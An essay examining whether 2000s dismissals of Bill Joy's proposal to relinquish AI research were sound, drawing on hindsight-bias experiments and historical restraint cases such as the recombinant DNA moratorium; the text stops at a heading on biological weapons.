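# Were the 2000s Dismissals of AI Relinquishment Sound?

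## The proposal to give up AI research and the objections made to it, 2000–2010

AI relinquishment is the proposal that humanity deliberately give up developing advanced artificial intelligence because the technology is too dangerous. The American computer scientist Bill Joy popularized the term in an April 2000 essay for *Wired*, which also covered two other technologies. Over the following decade, most people writing about the risks of advanced AI rejected the idea. Few of them denied the danger, but they argued that the proposal was unworkable because if one country or company stopped, others would continue, and no authority could police a ban. A third objection, that calling for restraint would provoke a backlash against those who called for it, is often listed with these two, but its place in the writing of that decade is much less certain.

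Relinquishment, in Joy's sense, means giving up a technology. It is easily confused with two milder kinds of restraint. A moratorium, or pause, halts a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. In a slowdown, AI development continues at a deliberately reduced pace. The difference matters in judging Joy's critics, because an argument that humanity can never renounce a technology for good may not count against a ten-year pause.

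### Joy's essay

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Joy was then chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with intelligent machines, gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage argued that people would drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but felt that the reasoning needed an answer. He then found much the same expectation in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who believed that robots would eventually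 succeed human beings.

The technologies Joy named were genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the atomic scale) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He called them "GNR" and considered them worse than the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century for two reasons. First, their products could copy themselves, so a single accident or attack might spread without limit, while a bomb explodes only once. Second, they would not need large facilities or rare raw materials. Nuclear weapons had required uranium or plutonium and closely guarded information, but Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough for GNR, so small groups or even individuals could do enormous harm. He added that companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

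Joy's worry about AI in particular rested on computer hardware. He had designed microprocessors, and until 1999 he expected improvements in chips to reach physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as circuit elements, changed his mind. He now expected improvement to continue for another thirty years, producing machines by 2030 that were a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That made an intelligent robot seem possible by then, and he saw only a small step from there to robots that made evolved copies of themselves. He did not claim to know how anyone would write the software. He said that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine in his own work, and that his long struggle to make software reliable was a reason to expect the project to go wrong.

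Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. Some people proposed leaving Earth to settle the galaxy, but he suspected that the danger would follow them. Others proposed defensive shields. Eric Drexler, who founded nanotechnology as a movement, had suggested an immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system might attack the biosphere itself, and that shields against all three technologies would come too late or do as much damage as the dangers they guarded against. He therefore settled on relinquishment, which meant that people should hold back from developing whatever is too dangerous, and to that end accept limits on "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

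Joy took his precedents from weapons control. His "shining example" was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. He argued that the decision was self-interested, since the weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would mainly have armed terrorists and rogue states. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then put the renunciation into international law. Joy also acknowledged failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear work to the United Nations, which never adopted it, and the arms race followed. Shortly before Joy wrote, the US Senate had rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests. He concluded that timing is decisive, because a race is very hard to end once it has begun.

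The passage on enforcement matters most for what came later, because in it Joy conceded much of what his critics would argue. He called verifying relinquishment "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". Nuclear work had been fairly easy to separate into civil and military parts, and radioactivity was easy to measure, but GNR offered neither advantage. A ban would therefore need inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as physical plants, and new protection for companies' trade secrets. Scientists would have to swear something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected "strong resistance" to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. He even wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, do not need mining and can be freely copied, which is very nearly the objection about enforcement that critics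 raised against him.

Joy left the term "relinquishment" vague. He did not list the AI research that should stop, draft a treaty, say who would decide, or specify how long the halt should last. He wrote that if humanity could agree on what it wanted, then it might understand what it can and should relinquish. His immediate hope was only for a wider discussion, for instance at the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had met since 1957 to discuss arms control. Critics had to supply the details themselves, so each attacked a somewhat different proposal.

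### The few who answered

Joy had many readers, but very few people had already thought about advanced AI as a danger, and most of them belonged to a few small organisations that wanted the new technologies to arrive. Drexler had started the Foresight Institute in the late 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. The Extropy Institute, which grew out of a magazine founded in 1988, was transhumanist, meaning that its members hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked only on AI, and its best-known writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky.

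The literature was thin. In a draft chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) reported that as of January 2006 he could find "no existing major works to cite". His search turned up brief non-technical papers whose only major reference in common was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He treated the standard AI textbook's section on ethics and risks as an exception. Among AI researchers generally, he found a taboo against even talking about human-level machines, which he attributed to fifty years of large promises and public embarrassment.

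A handful of people, most of them technologists and philosophers with a declared interest in seeing the technology built, settled the question among themselves in essays of a few pages. None of the replies below contains a worked case study of a technology ban or a model of a race. The dismissals may still be right, but they are informed opinion rather than the result of an inquiry, which affects how much weight they can carry.

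### The replies of 2000 to 2002

One of the earliest replies, and the harshest, was the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which the philosopher Max More, the institute's leading figure, wrote within weeks. He argued that relinquishment could not work and was wrong. He put the chance of global success at "practically zero" because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised them great material, medical and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no hope of stopping every company, government and hidden group from pursuing something less conspicuous. If only some countries held back, he argued, the outcome would be worse than if none did, because the responsible ones would have disarmed themselves and left the power to others.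 He concluded that open societies should speed up. He called relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that enforcing it by coercion would produce a dystopia.

The appeal to six billion people sets a standard that no law has ever met. A treaty binds governments, which bind their citizens without waiting for each one to consent. The comparison with nuclear weapons is a better argument because it at least concerns something that happened, though how far the spread of those weapons counts as a failure of restraint is open to dispute. More's moral charge does not depend on either argument. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he valued knowledge and overcoming human limits above safety. Evidence that bans are feasible could not change the mind of someone who holds that view. The view also suggests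 that his confidence that relinquishment was impractical never conflicted with what he wanted.

More said little about AI itself and gave no date. He remarked that its dangers had received less attention than those of nanotechnology, perhaps because AI seemed to move further away with every advance. He nevertheless called trying to prevent AI development futile, and wanted people to absorb the technology into their bodies and organisations so that no contest between humans and machines would arise.

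Kurzweil's reply appeared in October of the same year. It is milder and more interesting, because he shared Joy's forecast. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, recalled that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers technically impossible. He rejected only the remedy, and his case had several strands:

- Broad fields are not single projects that someone could cancel. Nanotechnology was the inevitable result of a trend toward smaller parts in every branch of engineering, pursued by a great many groups with different aims.
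- Benefits and dangers come from the same research. (He quoted Kaczynski for this point, as an observer who was right about the entanglement and wrong about the balance.) To cancel the one would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled too.
- In a competitive environment, giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".
- Abandoning a broad field would push it underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and leave the least responsible people, such as terrorists, with a monopoly of expertise.

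Kurzweil accepted some forms of relinquishment and said that he disagreed with Joy about its granularity. He endorsed the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline that nanotechnologists forgo building anything that can replicate in a natural environment, and he spoke well of a design in which replicators must fetch their instructions from a central secure server. He also accepted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. However, all his examples of acceptable relinquishment come from nanotechnology. He named no kind of AI research that anyone should give up, so it is unclear whether he would have considered, for example, a ban on machines above some level of ability fine-grained or broad.

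Kurzweil's remark about economic suicide holds only in a competitive environment, a condition he stated but did not pursue. A party that stops alone falls behind. If its competitors stop at the same time, no one falls behind, and the only loss is the benefits they all forgo. His argument is therefore strong against unilateral restraint but gives little reason to reject an agreement, except that each party would be tempted to cheat. His encouraging test case, computer viruses, is weaker. He pointed out that viruses self-replicate and that the defences against them have kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. But those defences improved through many survivable infections, whereas Joy feared accidents that no one would survive to learn from.

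Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted in *Technology Review* that anybody could choose the right technologies to forgo. The excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* do not mention rivals or inspectors. People cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good or bad on balance, he argued, yet Joy wanted such judgments in advance. He also argued that faster chips would not by themselves make machines smarter. He would not stop AI research over dangers supported only by imagination, and thought people should "wait to find out" whether there was better evidence for them. This position leaves room for stopping later if evidence emerges. It conflicts with Joy's only on timing, because Joy believed that waiting for proof might mean losing the chance to act.

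The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most careful version of the feasibility argument in his 2002 paper "Existential Risks". He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and at least for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. He also recognized that some technologies require a stricter ban than others. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating machines. The qualification about materials and plants matters most, because it means Bostrom's strong claim does not cover technologies that depend on either.

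### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

The writers at the Singularity Institute took the danger from AI more seriously than any of the others, but they also rejected relinquishment. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length account of how one might design a benevolent AI, compared three policies and put a minus sign in the headings for regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign in the heading for selective support. The institute called its goal Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits human beings and keeps its benevolent motives however much it improves itself.

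His 2006 chapter has the most developed argument of the period. It sorts strategies against catastrophe by how many people must take part. A local strategy needs one sufficiently able and well-funded group. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so a single defector can ruin it. He classes speeding up a desirable technology as local, and slowing a dangerous one as majoritarian and difficult. Halting or relinquishing a technology, he writes, "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy".

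The argument that relinquishment was "impossible" depended on a claim about how AI might develop. Yudkowsky thought AI might improve suddenly, because a machine able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good had called this process an intelligence explosion in 1965. It would end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. If one such system could decide the planet's future, everyone else's restraint would make no difference once somebody built it. Yudkowsky compared the situation to dealing cards from a deck, in which the ace of clubs must turn up eventually. He thought that building AIs with a fixed limit on their abilities would fail for the same reason, unless those AIs could stop others from building machines without the limit. He held that whether a single defector can cause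 a global catastrophe is a property of the technology, which people can no more change by decision than they can change the speed of light.

This argument has two gaps. The first is between never and not yet. Yudkowsky found it unbelievable that humanity would go on indefinitely without any mind ever exceeding the human level. That is an argument against permanent relinquishment, but against a twenty-year pause it shows only that the pause would end. Yudkowsky himself counted slowing among the things that sometimes succeed. The second gap concerns the number of possible defectors. Getting everyone who owns a computer to agree is hopeless. An agreement among five companies and two governments may also fail, but diplomats have some experience with that kind of problem. Which of these cases describes AI depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system, and that can change.

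Yudkowsky counted any technology that increases available computing power as a net harm, because more power lets people with less understanding build an AI and does nothing to make the AI friendly. He joked that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by a point every year and a half, and called this Moore's Law of Mad Science. By this reasoning, slower progress in chips would have been good. But he would have classed a campaign for it as majoritarian, and he said such campaigns can work for people who have decades, luck and a public already willing to listen. He warned that history books focus on the movements that succeeded. He also thought it far easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to achieve global political change, so he preferred to spend effort on making the first powerful AI friendly.

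By 2010 the institute's wording had softened. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dealt with Joy in a few sentences. They argued that AI could bring benefits as great as its dangers, and that these benefits, together with the competitive advantage AI confers, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", a much weaker claim than that enforcement would be impossible. They suspected that AI was primarily a software problem awaiting new insight, and thought there might be a glut of hardware by the time that insight came. They were not confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, but did not rule it out. Their list of useful research included international cooperation on AI and ways to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. They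 took the arms-race item from a paper that Carl Shulman, one of the group, had given in 2009.

In the same year, the legal scholar John McGinnis made the argument in a law review essay, "Accelerating AI". He thought a ban was unworkable, mainly because states would not give up the military uses of AI or trust one another to do so. He recommended that the American government support research on friendly AI instead of banning or heavily regulating the field.

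Nearly all these critics preferred to advance safety work faster than dangerous capabilities. For Kurzweil and More, that work was developing defences against runaway nanotechnology, while for the Singularity Institute it was developing a theory of Friendly AI. Bostrom called the general policy "differential technological development", which meant holding back harmful technologies where possible and speeding up protective ones.

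### The objections as claims that events can test

The objections were often stated so loosely that they are hard to prove wrong, since somebody will always be doing AI research somewhere and some people will break any ban. Testing the objections against the record requires first saying what would count as evidence for or against them.

The race objection is that if one country or company stops, others will carry on, so stopping is futile or harmful. Even if the others do carry on, that alone does not make stopping futile or harmful. If the leader halts and its nearest rival carries on from three years behind, the dangerous system still arrives three years later than it would have. For the objection to hold in full, the rivals must be close behind, or the leader's restraint must make them faster or let someone more reckless take the lead, as More feared. Cases in which a company held a product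 back and competitors filled the gap within weeks would support the objection, which would be weakened if rivals had matched the restraint or a state had declined to race although it could have. Writers in the 2000s mostly took competition for granted, though Joy at least asked what was driving it and noted that the United States, unlike during the Manhattan Project, was not at war with an implacable enemy.

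The enforcement objection is the claim that nobody could detect breaches of a ban on AI research, police the ban or make it last. These are separate difficulties, and a ban might overcome one but fail on another. Detection depends on how visible the work is. Joy and his critics both assumed that dangerous AI would need nothing conspicuous. Joy wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics required no large facilities, and the Singularity Institute expected the decisive step to be an insight about software. If that is right, inspectors would have to search every university office and home. Detection is easier if dangerous AI needs enormous quantities of special equipment, because inspectors can start by looking for the buildings that house it.

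A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In these later terms, the objection assumed that frontier models would need little training compute, or that the means of supplying it would be too common for anyone to track. Years afterwards, in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians on openparliament.ca, a witness recalled the old view that nobody could regulate AI because anyone could build it on a laptop in a garage. The witness thought this was no longer true because systems now took hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and highly specialised hardware. The witness was an advocate of international regulation, and the testimony alone only indicates what to investigate. It is also more relevant to detecting breaches of a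 ban than to making a ban last. If better methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires (rising algorithmic efficiency), a compute limit that catches everyone this year may catch few of them in ten years. Yudkowsky made the same point about hardware in his joke about the falling IQ.

The stronger the claim, the less evidence it takes to overturn it. One durable international halt on a comparable technology would seriously weaken More's claim of "practically zero". Kurzweil spoke of the disadvantage to a party that practises restraint alone, so the relevant evidence is what happened to those who tried it. Yudkowsky's "impossible" applies only where a single defector is enough to defeat the effort, and the Singularity Institute's "difficult" allows for success with sacrifices. Yudkowsky's preference for local strategies amounts to a bet that money and talent would do more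 good elsewhere, which could have been right even if a ban was feasible. It is also the hardest of these judgements to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the effort had been spent differently.

### Did anyone in the 2000s fear a backlash?

The backlash objection is that calling for restraint would turn the public, researchers or industry against those who call for it. People have used "backlash" to mean at least three things: the public rejects the advocates or their cause, industry and researchers organise against them, or the research moves underground to escape the rules. Only the third appears clearly in the replies to Joy.

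Kurzweil warned that a ban would drive research underground. That could happen once a government imposed a ban, but an essay advocating one would not cause it, and nobody in his account turns against the advocates. His warning belongs with the objection about enforcement, because it describes what happens when policing fails. It can be tested by asking whether banned or restricted research has continued in secret, and who carried it out.

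The fear about public opinion in 2000 was close to the reverse of the backlash objection. The Extropy Institute accused Joy of frightening a public that was already unreasonably afraid of genetic engineering. Max More worried that Joy's essay would find too many sympathetic readers and so slow progress. He mentioned crowds protesting against genetically modified crops, and wished that they would demonstrate for research against ageing. His worry implies that he expected calls for restraint to be popular, which fits badly with his other claim that humanity would never agree to hold back.

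The debate touched only briefly on organised opposition. Joy predicted resistance to inspections and the loss of privacy, but not to the people proposing them. Yudkowsky's description of a majoritarian campaign ends with "victory over opposing factions", so he assumed that such factions would exist, but he did not say who would fund them or how they would fight. His account of the AI profession comes closest to the modern worry. He reported that when someone spoke of Friendly AI, researchers took it as a boast that the speaker's own design was powerful enough to need it. This professional taboo kept the few people concerned with safety from being heard. But it applied to anyone who mentioned human-level AI, including those who wanted to build it, so it cannot count as a penalty for urging restraint.

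The full backlash objection, that an industry or an electorate would turn on the advocates of a pause, therefore seems to be mostly a later fear that people have read back into the decade. It is still worth testing, because it has guided the way cautious people speak in public. Surveys can show whether voters dislike calls to slow AI, and campaign spending can show whether companies punish the politicians who make them. But such spending would not vindicate the critics of the 2000s, because they did not predict it in their replies to Joy.

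## Psychological experiments: how to judge an old forecast without hindsight bias

Anyone who reads the replies to Joy today knows how AI developed after they were written. Psychologists have measured two ways in which knowing an outcome distorts judgment. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. It may make the critics of relinquishment seem to have missed things that nobody could have foreseen in 2000. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the person judging it knows what odds the decision-maker faced. It may make the critics' advice look wise or foolish when they were only lucky or unlucky.

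### The Gurkha experiment

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, first published in 1975) describes experiments in which students in Israel read a 150-word account of the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account left out how the war ended. Students then estimated how likely each of four endings had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of twenty read only the account. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of these groups read something false.

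Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings had the same effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had read no ending. Writers usually repeat the British figure, but it shows the largest gap in the study. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four stories, for 24 comparisons. The reported ending seemed likelier in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

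Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those who had read no ending. Hindsight can affect a reader of Bostrom's 2002 paper in the same way. His qualification about rare materials and large manufacturing plants stands out to someone who knows how much specialised hardware AI came to need, but it may have seemed routine in 2002.

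Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The average effect fell only from 10.8 to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered. This task is the closest to judging a writer from 2000, and the effect was still 8.7 points.

People can also misremember their own forecasts. In another study that Fischhoff reports, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they tried to recall these estimates up to six months later, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. What someone published in 2000 is therefore better evidence of what they expected then than what they say about it now.

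### How large the bias is and what reduces it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who do not. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reviewed 122 studies in *The hindsight bias*, reported a correlation of 0.17 and called the effect small. That correlation corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size, so the two results are close. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for trivia questions, and old forecasts about AI concern real events.

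Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons found an effect of 0.12. Two failures do not outweigh 95 studies, but 83 of those studies came from published work, and positive results are more likely to be published, so the real effect may be smaller than the average.

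Knowing about hindsight bias does little to remove it. Fischhoff concluded in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct past perspectives might have one. Yudkowsky explains the Gurkha experiment in his post *Hindsight bias*, but knowing the research does not make him or his critics immune.

The most promising remedy is to explain how things could have turned out differently. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes an experiment in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Those who first gave a reason why each of the competing diagnoses might have been right showed less bias than the others, but still showed some. Roese and Vohs advise considering no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could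 have happened. In the review by Guilbault and colleagues, however, studies that tried to reduce the bias found no less of it than the other studies did.

In one useful alternative history of AI, a small team built a powerful system on ordinary computers in about 2010, and the critics' doubts about enforcement would seem obviously right. In another, the major governments agreed on a limit soon after Joy's essay, and the same doubts would seem timid. A reader who finds both histories believable given what people knew in 2000 should be slow to call either view obvious.

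People should still learn from what happened. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing five balls, with replacement, from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. The first four draws give two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue. People should now put the probability of blue above 50%, because the fifth draw is evidence about the mixture, but it would be a mistake to criticise someone who said 50% before that draw. Similarly, events since 2000 can change what people should now believe about restraint without showing that the critics reasoned badly.

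### Judging a decision by its result

Even a judge who estimates the old odds correctly may let the result influence the verdict. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this by giving people the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the two descriptions were otherwise identical.

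Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with money, where no hidden medical knowledge could explain it. A man had to choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, they rated his choice higher if they read that he would have lost the gamble.

Most people reject this way of judging when asked. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey questioned after the medical experiment said that outcomes should not count, yet those seven showed the bias. Baron and Hershey's samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that outcomes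 should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that if an investigator does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is reasonable grounds for suspecting poor judgment. The critics of relinquishment published their reasons, so there is less need to judge their thinking by what happened afterwards.

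### Three questions about the same forecast

The critics made a forecast and gave advice, so judging them involves three separate questions. Did the forecast come true? Was it sound when made, meaning well supported by what the critics knew or could readily have found out? And was their advice right, given the stakes?

The answers can differ. A forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance may have good reasons and still get wet, while someone who guesses at random will sometimes be right. The advice depends on more than the forecast, because an attempt that will probably fail can still be worth making. Let *p* be the chance that a campaign for restraint succeeds and *B* the benefit if it does. Let *C* be the good that the same effort would have done elsewhere, and *H* the harm that a failed campaign would cause. On a simple expected-value calculation, the campaign is worth attempting if

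*p* × *B* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *H*.

If failure does no harm and the chance of success is 5%, the campaign is worthwhile whenever its benefit is more than twenty times what the effort would have achieved elsewhere. A person who believed that AI threatened everyone's life could therefore accept the critics' low odds and still reject their advice. But the critics' other arguments also matter. Yudkowsky's case for working on Friendly AI instead implies a large *C* (the value of the effort elsewhere), and More's warning about partial restraint implies a large *H* (the harm done by failure). Either could count against a campaign even with fair odds of success.

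### Impossible, unlikely and untried

A claim that something is impossible gives it a probability of zero, so one counterexample refutes it. An event with a 5% chance should happen about once in twenty attempts, so a single success does not refute someone who called it unlikely. Fischhoff made a similar point about nuclear war. Since none happened in the 1960s, we can rule out a claim that the chance of one was 100%, but nobody can disprove a claim that it was 7%, or even 98.6%.

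Evidence against a claim that success is unlikely has to come from many comparable cases. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, only about one in 400 series of twenty independent attempts would produce five or more successes. Efforts to restrain different technologies differ too much for this calculation to be more than a guide. A counterexample must also match the claim. A lasting ban on another technology would refute the claim that humanity can never give up any technology, but someone could still argue that AI is the exception.

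A forecast that restraint will fail may also go untested, because people who believe it have little reason to try restraint. The absence of successful restraint then seems to confirm the forecast. Similarly, a bank that refuses every applicant from one district never learns how many would have repaid their loans.

Suppose there was a 5% chance that anyone would seriously attempt restraint, and a 20% chance that an attempt would succeed. The chance of successful restraint would then be 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, so an observer would see no successful restraint 99% of the time. If success were impossible, the observer would always see none. The absence of successful restraint is therefore very weak evidence that success was impossible.

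The table shows how much different observations should change the beliefs of someone who began by giving each view a 50% chance, assuming that repeated attempts are independent.

| Observation | Probability if attempts succeed 20% of the time | Probability if success is impossible | New belief that success is impossible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No restraint, with no information about attempts | 99% | 100% | 50.3% |
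| One serious attempt fails | 80% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Five serious attempts all fail | 33% | 100% | 75.3% |
| One serious attempt succeeds | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Even one failed attempt at restraint is weak evidence that restraint could not work, though it is far more informative than no attempt at all. If nobody tried, restraint might still have worked, but the lack of attempts counts against a prediction that people would try. If a critic said only that governments would never agree to stop, their failure to agree counts in the critic's favour. The lack of attempts does not show that the critics prevented them. A few essays with a small readership probably influenced governments less than commercial and military interests did.

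### Tests for the objections

To judge an old forecast fairly, a later reader should take the claim as it was originally made, whether that was "impossible" or only "difficult to enforce". The reader should not exaggerate the claim to make it easier to refute, or soften it to rescue it.

What the author could have known also matters, and the best guide to that is what people wrote at the time. The opposite error to hindsight bias is to excuse every failed forecast by saying that the future was unknowable. Roese and Vohs note that people who say they could never have seen a failure coming are in effect absolving themselves of blame. The excuse is reasonable for an author who expressed doubt, but not for one who was nearly certain, because if the future was unknowable, near-certainty was a mistake from the start. A contemporary who disagreed and proved right is relevant evidence only if he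 or she gave reasons that others could have checked, since among enough guesses some will be right by luck.

The absence of restraint should count as a failure only if someone attempted restraint. In a serious attempt, someone with the power to stop or slow the work does so and gives something up as a result. A petition tests whether the petitioners can persuade people with that power, but it cannot show whether a halt would have held.

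Evidence about a slowdown may not apply to a full halt. If a company delays a product for six months, that shows delay is possible, but not that a permanent ban could last.

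## Historical cases: technologies that were restrained and technologies that were not

The replies to Joy relied on the historical claim that people do not give up useful technologies. Joy's critics could have checked this, because by 2002 governments or scientists had tried to restrain genetic engineering, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, the chemicals that destroy ozone, and human cloning, and the results were public. The claim is false as a universal rule, because the ozone treaty took a profitable product off nearly every market. It holds up better for technologies that many people can pursue cheaply and out of sight, which is how Joy's critics pictured AI.

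### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene. Mertz dropped the experiment and Berg suspended that line of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that other researchers then took the lead. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned frog DNA in bacteria with Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They chose genes that seemed safer than those from SV40. Berg stopped alone and lost his lead within two years, much as the race objection would predict.

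The next attempt was collective. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for careful thought. This moratorium on part of the field lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

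The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, state that everyone observed the moratorium. It had no inspectors, so we can say only that no breach came to light. Rivalry continued during the moratorium. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were running a "closed shop". The colleague said they had their first results and would probably go on exploring them while telling everyone else to wait. Commercial interest also appeared early. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which did not break the moratorium because the letter deferred experiments, not patents.

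The conference ended the pause for most experiments. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching containment to the estimated risk and using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. It still deferred experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms or with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in July 1976. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold its grants.

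Yi describes how researchers in the commercial race to make insulin broke those rules or worked around them. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. He used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, not knowing the difference. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones before destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. Boyer's new company, Genentech, lawfully avoided the rules, which covered natural DNA, by building an insulin gene artificially. By late 1978 the NIH was relaxing the rules.

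Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The fears of 1974 were mostly mistaken, so nobody learned whether scientists would have held back for decades from something that really was dangerous. Berg doubted that the method would work again where economic interests and moral values conflict. He thought the scientists at Asilomar had reached a settlement before entrenched opposition could form.

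The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), eventually looked into this precedent. MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), which appeared fifteen years after Joy's essay, introduced a 67-page study by the researcher Katja Grace, who set out to find out whether the familiar story was true and what it might teach people worried about AI.

### Biological weapons

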